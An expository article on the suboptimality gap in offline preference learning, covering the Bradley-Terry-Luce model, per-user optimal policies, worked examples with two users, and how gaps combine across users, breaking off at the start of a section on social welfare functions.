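# The suboptimality gap in offline preference learning: expected reward and the best policy for each user

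## Learning a policy from recorded comparisons

Offline preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn how to act from a fixed record of people's choices between two options. Developers use it to bring a language model's replies closer to what people want, and online services use it to recommend films or products. The record holds choices rather than scores because people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to score each one, as Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) note in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*.

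The theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act to collect reward. A context x, which some papers call the state, is what the system responds to. An action a is something the system can do in that context. A policy π assigns each context an action or a probability distribution over actions. A user u is a person whose preferences the policy should serve.

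Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" to a chatbot. One possible reply offers comfort through the person's faith, and another is secular and says that healing takes time. The message is the context, each reply is an action, and the language model that produces replies is the policy. An annotator, whom the developer hires to compare replies, reads both and picks one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) chose this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* because some users want the first reply and others want the second.

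In film recommendation, the context might be the time of day and the category the user is browsing, and the two actions are two films. Comparisons can be derived from existing ratings without asking the user anything. *When Less Is More* (2025) takes films with at least 200 ratings in MovieLens, a collection of ratings from a recommendation platform, and pairs those that the same person rated differently. A user who gave one film five stars and another three has, in effect, chosen the first.

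### The offline dataset

For each user u the learner has a list of N_u tuples (x, a, a′, y): a context, two actions, and the choice between them. The entry y is 1 if the user picked a and 0 if the user picked a′. With two annotators, A and B, the record might begin like this:

| User | Context x | Action a | Action a′ | Choice y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm struggling with a loss" | Faith-based reply | Secular reply | 1 |
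| B | "I'm struggling with a loss" | Faith-based reply | Secular reply | 0 |
| A | A request for a weekend itinerary | Detailed plan | Three short suggestions | 0 |

The first column matters because it identifies the user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of people every time, or mix the two answers in proportion, which disappoints everyone about half the time. To do better, the learner has to know who made each choice. An anonymous label is enough, but not every dataset has one. Zhang and colleagues report that the widely used HH dataset does not separate its 169,352 comparisons by annotator. PRISM and their own Community Alignment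 dataset do, with medians of 19 and 67 comparisons per person.

Real records are also more complicated than a list of pairs. Annotators for Community Alignment picked one reply out of four, which yields three pairs with the same winner. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform of the same name where contributors move a slider from 0 to 100 to indicate which of two YouTube videos should be widely recommended. The basic theory reduces each comparison to a pair and a binary choice. It also assumes that the choices are independent given the pairs, which is false when three pairs come from a single decision.

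In offline learning, the learner has only the recorded comparisons. It cannot request missing ones, or try out its policy and correct it after seeing how people react. These limits are common where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives precision medicine and autonomous driving as examples. Liu and colleagues call learning only from the record the pure offline setting, and contrast it with one in which the learner may choose a limited number of extra questions to ask the user it is trying to serve.

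This restriction causes problems when the recorded comparisons cover some kinds of reply much less than others. Zhang and colleagues sampled replies to everyday prompts from 21 language models, drawing each reply independently, as is usual. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies contained at least one that expressed traditional values. If annotators never see a faith-based reply, the dataset cannot show who would have preferred it. An offline learner cannot fill this gap by collecting new comparisons, as an online learner could.

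### From rewards to choices

To get from choices to a policy, the theory supposes that each user attaches a number, the reward, to every action in every context. The standard assumption is that this reward is linear:

r_u(x, a) = θ_u · φ(x, a)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describes the action in its context. The vector θ_u is user u's list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Users share the same features and differ only in their weights.

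Suppose d = 2, where the first feature measures religious content and the second measures practical advice. The faith-based reply has features (0.8, 0) and the secular one has (0, 0.6). If A's weights are (0.8, −0.6), A's reward is 0.64 for the faith-based reply and −0.36 for the secular one, a difference of 1. If B's weights are (−0.8, 0.6), B's rewards are −0.64 and 0.36, so the secular reply is better for B by 1.

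In a language model, these features come from a neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers. The last hidden layer turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers that usually have no plain meaning. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take that list as φ, and Liu and colleagues interpret θ_u as a final layer specific to each user. Both papers treat φ as known and fixed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because OpenAI's InstructGPT, their running example, allows φ to change while the reward model trains.

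The error from this simplification depends on where the features come from. Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length. They trained one set of features on data separated by rater, froze them, and fitted new weights for each unseen user from ten comparisons. The resulting rewards predicted those users' other choices about 70% of the time. When they fitted personal weights to features from a model trained on all the raters pooled together, the predictions were no better than those of a single reward for everyone. So a linear reward can fail simply because φ leaves out what people disagree about. However, the simulated users had linear rewards by construction, so the experiment is not evidence that real people do.

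Users do not report rewards, so the theory also needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

P(u prefers a to a′ in context x) = σ(r_u(x, a) − r_u(x, a′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In the example, A picks the faith-based reply 73% of the time and B picks it 27% of the time. A single recorded choice is weak evidence of a user's preference, since more than a quarter of A's choices on this pair would be for the reply with the lower reward for A.

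The model is much older than its use in machine learning. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) dates its introduction by Zermelo to 1929 and its formalisation by Bradley and Terry to 1952. Luce's name comes from his 1959 axiom that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on the other options available.

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a given prompt changes no probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward. This does not matter for choosing a policy, because a policy only has to rank the actions within each context.

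BTL gives each action a single number, so it rules out cycles, in which a user tends to prefer the first reply to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Fang and colleagues describe the lost flexibility in terms of free parameters. Ten options form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own probability, but BTL describes all of them with nine numbers. The scale that theorists choose can restrict the model further. Liu and colleagues assume that the feature vector and the weight vector each have length at most 1, so reward differences never exceed 2 and no user can favour one action over another more than 88% of the time. Zhu and colleagues leave both limits as free constants, which allows for users with stronger preferences.

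### Estimating the weights

Given the BTL model, the learner looks for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). Write z_i = φ(x_i, a_i) − φ(x_i, a′_i) for the difference between the features of the two actions in comparison i. For one user, the MLE is the θ that maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i [ y_i log σ(θ · z_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−θ · z_i) ]

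Each comparison contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the user's choice. This is logistic regression with z_i as the input and y_i as the outcome. With φ fixed, the problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

If a user compared the same two replies 100 times and picked the first reply 73 times, the estimated reward difference would be log(73/27), or about 1. If the user picked the first reply all 100 times, the estimate would not be finite, because a larger difference always makes the record more probable. Fang and colleagues describe the same problem for a player who beats every opponent. The usual remedies limit the size of the weights. Zhu and colleagues consider only weight vectors up to a set length, while Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, where λ is a small positive constant.

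The shortage of data is a harder problem. The last hidden layer of a large language model can have thousands of units, so θ_u can have thousands of entries, but the median annotator in Community Alignment supplied 67 comparisons. Many weight vectors will fit so few choices equally well, and they may rank replies that the annotator never saw in different orders. Barreto and colleagues address this by learning a short list of features, 32 in several of their experiments, from many raters together. Liu and colleagues instead look for users with similar weights and pool their comparisons.

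Once the learner has an estimate of θ_u, it can use the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward in each context. This policy ignores how uncertain the estimate is, and theorists often prefer a more cautious, "pessimistic" rule. A program can compute the estimated reward of every film on a short list, but not of every possible reply to a prompt, so developers usually adjust the language model step by step towards replies with a high estimated reward. The whole procedure, from human comparisons through a reward model to an adjusted policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

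### One decision per context

In the setting so far, the policy sees a context and takes one action, which earns a reward but doesn't affect which context comes next. Theorists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because choosing an action is like choosing a lever to pull, and the context helps predict which lever is likely to pay out. A whole reply counts as one action, even though a language model writes it word by word. This is reasonable for a single question and answer, but less so for a long conversation, where the first reply affects what the person writes next. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to sequences of decisions, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies the case where people compare two entire sequences.

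### Where the criterion came from

The theory evaluates a policy by its suboptimality gap, the expected reward that a user loses because the policy is not the best one for that user. This criterion predates the work on comparisons. Jin and colleagues used it in 2020 for offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed record of past decisions and the rewards that followed. They measured the loss from a given starting state. Earlier theory had mostly assumed that the record covered the possible situations well, but they dropped that assumption and studied how the loss depends on the data the learner has.

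Zhu and colleagues applied the criterion to comparisons in 2023. Their dataset contains rankings instead of rewards, and they average the loss over a distribution of prompts. They still assume that one weight vector underlies all the choices, so their optimal policy is the same for every user.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to individual users by giving each annotator a separate weight vector on shared features. They proved a bound on the loss for each annotator, and another for a new user who provides a small set of comparisons after the features have been learned. The proofs assume that the annotators' weight vectors are diverse enough to span all the directions in which preferences can vary.

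In October 2025, Liu and colleagues studied how small the gap can be for one "test user" when the learner can also use other users' comparisons. They assume that users fall into groups whose members have identical weights, but the learner knows neither the groups nor how many there are. The paper has since appeared in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under a new title, *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*. The new abstract places more emphasis on poor coverage, where a fixed dataset may contain little information about the actions the user would like best.

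## The expected-reward objective and the gap for one user

A policy can suit a user in one context and not in another, so the suboptimality gap averages the user's loss over contexts.

### Definitions

Liu and colleagues define the gap in terms of two other quantities:

J_u(π) = E_{x∼ρ}[ r_u(x, π(x)) ]

π*_u = arg max_π J_u(π)

SubOpt_u(π) = J_u(π*_u) − J_u(π)

The context distribution ρ gives the probability of each context, and E_{x∼ρ} means the average over contexts with those probabilities as weights. The action that the policy takes in context x is π(x), and r_u(x, π(x)) is the reward that user u attaches to it. So J_u(π), the expected reward, is what u gets from the policy on average. With a finite number of contexts it is a plain weighted sum:

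J_u(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) r_u(x, π(x))

The "arg max" is the policy for which this number is highest, written π*_u and called the per-user optimal policy. SubOpt_u(π) is the expected reward that u loses by using π instead of π*_u. Both have the subscript u because two users can have different optimal policies, and the same policy can have a small gap for one user and a large gap for another. The distribution ρ has no subscript because Liu and colleagues use the same one for everybody, although real users ask different questions.

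The reward in these formulas is the user's true reward, which generates the user's choices through the BTL model. The learner has only an estimate of this reward, so it cannot calculate the gap from the record. A theorist can still prove how large the gap is likely to be, and an experimenter who simulates users can calculate it exactly.

In these formulas the policy picks a single action in each context, but a language model usually samples its reply. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) covers this case by replacing r_u(x, π(x)) with the average reward of the replies the policy gives in context x, leaving the rest of the definition unchanged.

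When the reward is linear, the average can move inside the formula. Write φ̄(π) for the average of the feature vector φ(x, π(x)) over contexts. Then

J_u(π) = θ_u · φ̄(π) and SubOpt_u(π) = θ_u · (φ̄(π*_u) − φ̄(π))

Under this assumption, a user's expected reward depends on the policy only through d numbers, the policy's average features. Two policies could choose different replies to every prompt and still have the same expected reward for every user, if their replies contain the same amount of religious content, practical advice and every other feature when averaged over prompts.

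### The best action in each context

If the policy can be any rule at all, there is no need to search through whole policies to find π*_u. In the weighted sum above, the choice of π(x) for one context appears in one term only, and changing it leaves all the other terms alone. The sum is therefore highest when each term is as high as possible, which means that the optimal policy picks the user's best action in each context separately:

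π*_u(x) = arg max_a r_u(x, a)

If several actions tie for best, we can use any of them. If there are infinitely many actions, a best one may not exist, so we have to assume that one does.

The optimal policy therefore does not depend on ρ. Making a context more common makes its action matter more, but doesn't change which action is best. The only exception is a context with probability zero, where the policy can do anything without affecting the average. *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting* (Kallus, 2019) uses this fact to make it easier to learn treatment rules from existing records in which some groups of people rarely received some of the treatments. Since the optimal rule is the same under any positive weighting of the contexts, the learner may give more weight to the people for whom the records are most informative. This argument can fail if the policy has to come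 from a restricted class, such as short decision trees or policies that several users share.

The size of the gap does depend on ρ. Write g_u(x) for the loss in context x, which is the reward of the best action there minus the reward of the policy's action:

g_u(x) = max_a r_u(x, a) − r_u(x, π(x))

The suboptimality gap is the average of g_u(x) over ρ. A mistake by the policy adds twice as much to the gap if its context comes up twice as often.

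### An example with two users

Suppose there are two contexts. In x₁ someone asks a factual question, and in x₂ someone asks what an error message means. The policy can give a short reply or a detailed one. The table shows the rewards of two users.

| Context | Probability | A, short | A, detailed | B, short | B, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, factual question | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
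| x₂, error message | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

User A likes a short answer to a factual question and a detailed explanation of an error. A's optimal policy is worth 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. A policy that always gives the short reply is worth 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, so its gap for A is 0.18. The losses give the same answer: the policy loses nothing in x₁ and 0.6 in x₂, and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. User B prefers detail in both contexts. With two contexts and two actions there are only four policies that do not randomise:

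| Policy | J_A | Gap for A | J_B | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short in x₁, detailed in x₂ | 0.97 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Always short | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Always detailed | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Detailed in x₁, short in x₂ | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

A's optimal policy has a gap of 0.49 for B, and B's optimal policy has a gap of 0.56 for A. If error messages had probability 0.7, A's optimal policy would not change, but the gap of "always short" would rise from 0.18 to 0.42.

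The gap is never negative. No action can have a higher reward than the best action in the same context, so every loss g_u(x) is at least zero, and so is the average loss. The gap is zero only if the contexts with a positive loss have total probability zero, so a policy with zero gap acts optimally for this user in almost every context. When there are finitely many contexts, this means every context that has positive probability.

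A policy that chooses between the short and the detailed reply with equal probability has a gap of 0.37 for A, halfway between 0.18 and 0.56. Expected reward averages over the policy's own randomness as well as over contexts, so the gap of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their gaps. For one user, randomising can therefore never beat the better of the two policies. A policy that samples its replies has a gap of zero only if, in almost every context, it puts all its probability on replies that tie for best. Language models normally spread their probability over many replies of varying quality, so their gap for a given user will usually be above zero even when the best reply is also the most likely one.

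### Reward levels and reward units

We cannot learn the absolute level of a user's rewards from comparisons, but the gap does not depend on it. Suppose we add a number c(x), which can vary with the context but not with the action, to all of u's rewards. The expected reward of every policy, including the optimal one, changes by the average of c(x) over ρ, so this amount cancels when we subtract. For example, if we add 1 to both of B's rewards in x₁, every entry in the J_B column goes up by 0.7 and the gaps for B stay the same.

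*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that such a change does not alter the choice probabilities. The gap is therefore unaffected by exactly the kind of change that cannot be detected from the choices.

Because of this invariance, only differences between policies for the same user have a meaning here. A 's percentage of the optimum is meaningless because it changes when we add a constant to A's rewards. "Always short" earns 0.79 out of a possible 0.97 for A, or 81% of the optimum, but adding 1 to all of A's rewards makes this 1.79 out of 1.97, or 91%, without changing any of A's choices. Rewards also can't be compared between users, so the table doesn't show that A is better off with "always short", at 0.79, than B is with B's own optimal policy, at 0.74.

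The unknown level can also leave the weights undetermined. Suppose each action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the others. Adding the same number to every weight then shifts all the rewards equally, so infinitely many weight vectors explain the choices equally well. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to add up to zero, which singles out one vector without affecting the gap.

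Multiplying the rewards is a different matter. If we double all of A's rewards, A's optimal policy does not change, but every gap for A doubles. So a gap of 0.18 means nothing until we know the unit, and the unit comes from the noise in the user's choices. A more general version of the BTL model has a noise scale τ:

P(u prefers a to a′ in context x) = σ((r_u(x, a) − r_u(x, a′)) / τ)

Doubling both the rewards and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine the two separately. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how a user weighs several known qualities of a text. They keep τ in the model and fix the scale of the weights by making them add up to 1. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both set τ to 1 instead and let the length of the weight vector represent the strength of the preference.

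With τ = 1, a reward difference is the logarithm of the odds with which the user prefers one action to the other. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The gap can then be written without mentioning rewards at all:

SubOpt_u(π) = E_{x∼ρ}[ log( P / (1 − P) ) ], where P is the probability that u prefers π*_u(x) to π(x)

The gap is therefore the average log-odds that the user would pick the optimal response over the policy's response. It can also be expressed in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses the standard conversion, in which one unit of BTL reward is 400 / log 10, or about 174, Elo points, so A's gap of 0.18 is about 31 points. The paper also warns against subtracting ratings from separate sets of contestants, because each set has its own zero point. Each context also has its own zero point, so the theory subtracts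 rewards only within a context and then averages the differences.

A unit based on noise makes different users' gaps hard to compare. Suppose a third user, C, has the same tastes as A but chooses more consistently, with half the noise. In BTL units C's rewards are twice A's, so the gap of "always short" is also twice as large for C, at 0.36. In x₂, A would pick the detailed reply 65% of the time and C 77% of the time. C may only be paying more attention when choosing, so the larger gap doesn't show that C suffers twice as much from the short reply.

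The assumptions about scale also limit the size of the gap. Reward differences never exceed 2 in Liu and colleagues' model, so no gap can exceed 2. A gap of 0.18 is 9% of this maximum, but it would be a smaller share of the maximum in a model that allows longer weight vectors.

### What a gap of a given size means

Since the gap is an average of losses that are never negative, it limits how often large losses can occur. Take a policy with a gap of 0.05. If contexts with a loss of 0.5 or more had a total probability above 10%, they alone would contribute more than 0.05 to the average. So their probability is at most 10%. This is Markov's inequality, and for any threshold t above zero it gives

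P( g_u(x) ≥ t ) ≤ SubOpt_u(π) / t

For A and the policy "always short", the inequality limits losses of 0.6 or more to 0.18 / 0.6 = 30% of contexts. This limit is exact here because x₂ has probability 0.3 and loss 0.6, but the true share is usually lower. When t is no larger than the gap, the limit is 100% or more and so gives no information.

Losses can be spread differently across contexts and still give the same average. A gap of 0.05 could come from a loss of 0.05 in every context, which the user would hardly notice, picking the optimal response over the policy's 51% of the time. It could also come from a loss of 2 in 2.5% of contexts and none elsewhere, and in those contexts the user would pick the optimal response 88% of the time.

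*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines the suboptimality gap as the largest loss in any context, not the average. By this definition, the gap of "always short" for A is 0.6. The same policy can look good under one definition and bad under the other, as a construction in the paper shows. There are N contexts with two actions each, and the first action is always better. The feature difference between the two actions is the same in every context but one, so comparisons in those other contexts all give the same information. A learner who asks for comparisons in a few randomly chosen contexts will probably miss the exceptional one, and the maximum likelihood estimate then ranks the two actions in that context in the wrong order.

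The loss in the exceptional context is log(N − 1). With 1,000 contexts and 50 comparisons, this failure has at least a 90% chance of happening, and the worst-case gap is 6.9, large enough that the user would pick the better action 99.9% of the time. If all the contexts are equally likely, the average gap is 0.007. The average is probably the more useful number for film recommendations, but the worst case could matter more for a medical chatbot, where the exceptional context might be an emergency. In that case, a bound on the expected loss would give little reassurance.

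### The gap as a preference probability

It is also possible to translate the gap into how often the user would prefer the optimal response. In a single context, the BTL model gives this probability as σ(g_u(x)). The loss is never negative, and for positive numbers the sigmoid function is concave, meaning that its slope gets flatter as the loss grows. For a concave function, the average of the outputs is at most the output at the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

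E_{x∼ρ}[ σ(g_u(x)) ] ≤ σ( SubOpt_u(π) )

If a policy has a gap of 0.18, the user prefers the optimal reply to the policy's with an average probability of at most σ(0.18), about 54.5%. The exact figure for A is 54.4%. In x₁ the two replies are the same, which counts as 50%, and in x₂ A prefers the detailed reply with a probability of 64.6%. The same inequality holds for policies that sample their replies, because the argument also works when we average over the replies. The probability exceeds 50% by at most a quarter of the gap, since the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4.

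The preference rate of 54.5% depends heavily on how we count identical responses. If we leave out the 70% of cases where A sees the same reply twice, A prefers the optimal policy 64.6% of the time, though the gap is still 0.18. Shen and colleagues report "decided" win rates, which leave out ties, and supplementary scores that count each tie as half a win.

Conversely, inferring the gap from a preference rate requires a limit on the rewards. In Das and colleagues' construction with 1,000 equally likely contexts, the user prefers the optimal response 50.05% of the time on average. Increasing the loss in the exceptional context would barely change this rate, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it would increase the gap without limit. If no reward difference exceeds 2, as Liu and colleagues assume, the average preference rate exceeds 50% by at least 0.19 times the gap, because the sigmoid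 lies above the straight line that joins its values at 0 and 2. An average preference rate of 55% for the optimal response would then correspond to a gap between 0.20 and 0.26.

This comparison helps interpret theorems about the gap, though nobody can use it to measure the gap in practice because the optimal policy isn't available. If the BTL model is right about the user, a proof that the gap is at most 0.18 also proves that this user would rarely have a strong reason to prefer the optimal policy.

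### Accuracy of the reward model

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of reply pairs the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. The gap can be zero even when accuracy is low, and it can be large even when accuracy is high.

Suppose a prompt has four possible replies, with true rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. One reward model ranks the best reply first but reverses the order of the other three. It ranks three of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 50%, yet the greedy policy picks the best reply and has a gap of zero. Another model swaps only the top two replies. Its accuracy is 83%, but the greedy policy picks the second-best reply and has a gap of 0.6. More generally, a model that ranks the best of n replies first and reverses the rest has an accuracy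 of 2/n, which approaches zero as n grows, while the gap remains zero.

Zhu and colleagues evaluate a learned reward by the suboptimality gap of its greedy policy, because developers use the reward model to train a policy, and an error that never changes the chosen action does no harm. However, the trained language model may have a different gap, since training adjusts the model step by step and may stop well short of the greedy policy.

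Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If the reward model gives almost the same reward to all the replies that the language model is likely to write, training changes the language model only slowly. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows as the variance of those rewards shrinks. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with one whose accuracy is at most 2/n. The proof of this comparison uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each reply, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters show the same interplay between accuracy and variance.

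The problem also arises with reward models for individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces. The paper therefore checks whether the benchmark's scores agree with the results of using the reward models both to pick the best of several sampled replies and to train a policy. Unlike the suboptimality gap, which compares two policies, the proxy gap compares two ways of evaluating a reward model.

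### Regret and reward margins

In online learning, the learner acts while it learns, and every poor response along the way costs the user something. Theorists therefore add up the gaps of all the policies that the learner uses:

Regret(T) = SubOpt_u(π_1) + SubOpt_u(π_2) + … + SubOpt_u(π_T)

Using "always short" with user A for 1,000 rounds gives a cumulative regret of 180, although the policy's gap stays at 0.18. If the gap in round t is 1/t, the regret after a million rounds is about 14, but the last policy's gap is one millionth. The regret after T rounds, divided by T, is the average gap of the policies used, which may be much larger than the last policy's gap.

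An offline learner takes no actions while people produce the record, so it has no such losses to add up. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses both kinds of learning, and therefore uses the sum for online learning and a single gap for offline learning. Its "temperature-zero regret" is the expected reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest, which is the suboptimality gap of the greedy policy. This is close to simple regret in the bandit literature, the loss from the learner's final choice.

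Some papers subtract a KL penalty from the expected reward before comparing policies. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) defines both versions and uses the one without the penalty as its common measure of performance. A policy that is optimal with the penalty will usually have a positive gap without it, because the penalty discourages the policy from moving all its probability to the best response.

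The word "gap" has another meaning in work on bandit problems, where the suboptimality gap of an action is the reward of the best action minus the reward of that action. The reward margin is the smallest such gap, the one between the best and second-best actions. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), which also averages the loss over users, calls this margin the "reward gap" and assumes that it never falls below some positive number. A's margins are 0.8 in x₁ and 0.6 in x₂, and B's are 0.7 and 0.2. These margins describe how strongly each user prefers the best action, and they do not depend on the learner's policy.

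Margins help interpret a policy's gap. Whenever a policy picks the wrong action, it loses at least the margin in that context, so the probability of a wrong action is at most the policy's gap divided by the smallest margin. For A, "always short" is wrong 30% of the time and has a gap of 0.18. For B, the policy that gives a detailed reply in x₁ and a short one in x₂ is also wrong 30% of the time, but its gap is only 0.06, because B cares much less about the difference in x₂.

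## Averages over users, shared policies and changed contexts

The gap SubOpt_u(π) is defined for one user, and Liu and colleagues prove their bound for whichever user the learner has to serve. A developer who gives the same model to thousands of people usually wants one number for all of them. The developer can combine the users' gaps or rewards in several ways, and the choice can change which policy ranks best.

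### Averaging over users

Give each user u a weight w_u, such as the probability that the next request comes from u, so that the weights add up to 1. Write π_u for the policy that serves user u. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang averages the loss over contexts and users together:

AvgGap(π) = Σ_u w_u SubOpt_u(π_u) = E_{x∼ρ, u∼w}[ max_a r_u(x, a) − r_u(x, π_u(x)) ]

This criterion still measures each user's loss against that user's own best action. A personalised policy can bring this loss to zero by choosing the best action for each user, but a shared policy usually can't because it treats all users alike in the same context.

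Users A and B from the earlier example disagree about x₁, the factual question, but both want a detailed reply to x₂, the error message. With equal weights, their gaps combine as follows:

| Shared policy | Average gap | Larger of the two gaps | Gap to the best shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short in x₁, detailed in x₂ | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Always short | 0.365 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Always detailed | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.035 |
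| Detailed in x₁, short in x₂ | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.155 |

The best shared policy gives the short response in x₁ and the detailed one in x₂. A's gap is 0, B's is 0.49 and the average is 0.245. More data cannot remove this loss, because the table already uses the true rewards and no shared policy is best for both users in x₁.

In general, the smallest average gap that a shared policy can have is

L = E_{x∼ρ}[ Σ_u w_u max_a r_u(x, a) − max_a Σ_u w_u r_u(x, a) ]

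The first term lets each user have a different action, and the second picks one action for everybody. In x₁ the two terms are 0.9 and 0.55, and in x₂ both are 0.75, so L = 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. L is never negative, since a personalised policy can always give every user the same action. It is zero if every context has an action that is best for all users, even if they rank the other actions differently. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to AI agents that plan and use tools, where one user might want a day in Tokyo built around museums and another a day built around anime.

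The average gap of any shared policy is L plus its gap to the best shared policy. For "always short", that is 0.245 + 0.12 = 0.365. Learning can reduce only the second term. A paper that measures the gap against the best shared policy may therefore correctly report a gap of zero for a policy that is 0.49 worse for B than B's own best policy.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a related result for groups of users. They compare the policy trained on a single pooled reward with the best policy for one group, with a KL penalty on both. Their lower bound on the difference is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback. The factor ε is defined relative to some other group, and measures how much further this group's choice probabilities are from that reference group's than those of the next most distant group. The bound is larger for small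 and unusual groups, and does not depend on the number of comparisons. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but did not make them concise.

Pooling can also prevent the learner from finding the best shared policy. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. With unlimited anonymous data, Direct Preference Optimization instead favours responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. Their example has three equally common types of reader:

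| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium one wins slightly more than half of its comparisons, so training favours it. The gap between the medium summary and the best shared policy is 0.33, and L is another 1.67. To remove the gap of 0.33, the learner needs some information about which choices came from the same person or type of person.

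### The worst-off user

An average can hide a small group. If A-type users make up only 10% of the population, the best shared policy is "always detailed", with an average gap of 0.056. The A-type users each have a gap of 0.56. A stricter criterion uses the largest gap:

WorstGap(π) = max_u SubOpt_u(π)

Here u can also stand for a group whose members share a reward. The average gap can't exceed the largest gap, whatever the weights, so the largest gap is a useful bound when nobody knows who will use the system.

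Randomising can help under this criterion, although it never helps when there is only one user. Suppose the policy gives the short reply in x₁ with probability 8/15 and always gives the detailed reply in x₂. Then A and B each have a gap of 0.261, which is the lowest possible worst gap. Without randomising, the lowest is 0.49. Randomising raises the average gap from 0.245 to 0.261.

Chakraborty and colleagues use a different worst-case rule. Apart from the KL penalty, they maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, min_u J_u(π). Among the four policies in the table, this rule selects "always detailed", whose lowest reward, A's 0.41, is higher than that of any other policy. But if we add 1 to both of B's rewards in x₁, the rule selects "short in x₁, detailed in x₂" instead, with a lowest reward of 0.95. This change doesn't affect B's choices, so no amount of comparison data could determine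 which policy the rule selects.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this objection. They consider rules that combine the users' rewards for a response into one score and must rank the responses the same way under every set of rewards that fits the choice probabilities. Under weak conditions, the score must be a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant, so it can't be the minimum reward. WorstGap avoids this problem because the unknown level cancels in each user's gap. Both WorstGap and the average gap still have the problem of units, so they give extra weight to people who choose more consistently.

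Small groups also cause a statistical problem. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Maximising the lowest group reward brought the minority close to parity only when it made up about 20% of the population. This method fits a separate reward model to each group, and the model's error grows as the group's data shrink. Training can therefore target the worst-off group and still fail to help it because the reward model is wrong about what the group wants. More comparisons from that group would reduce this error but not L.

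### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function is a rule from economics that turns everyone's rewards into one number. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, use such functions to define the gap for M people:

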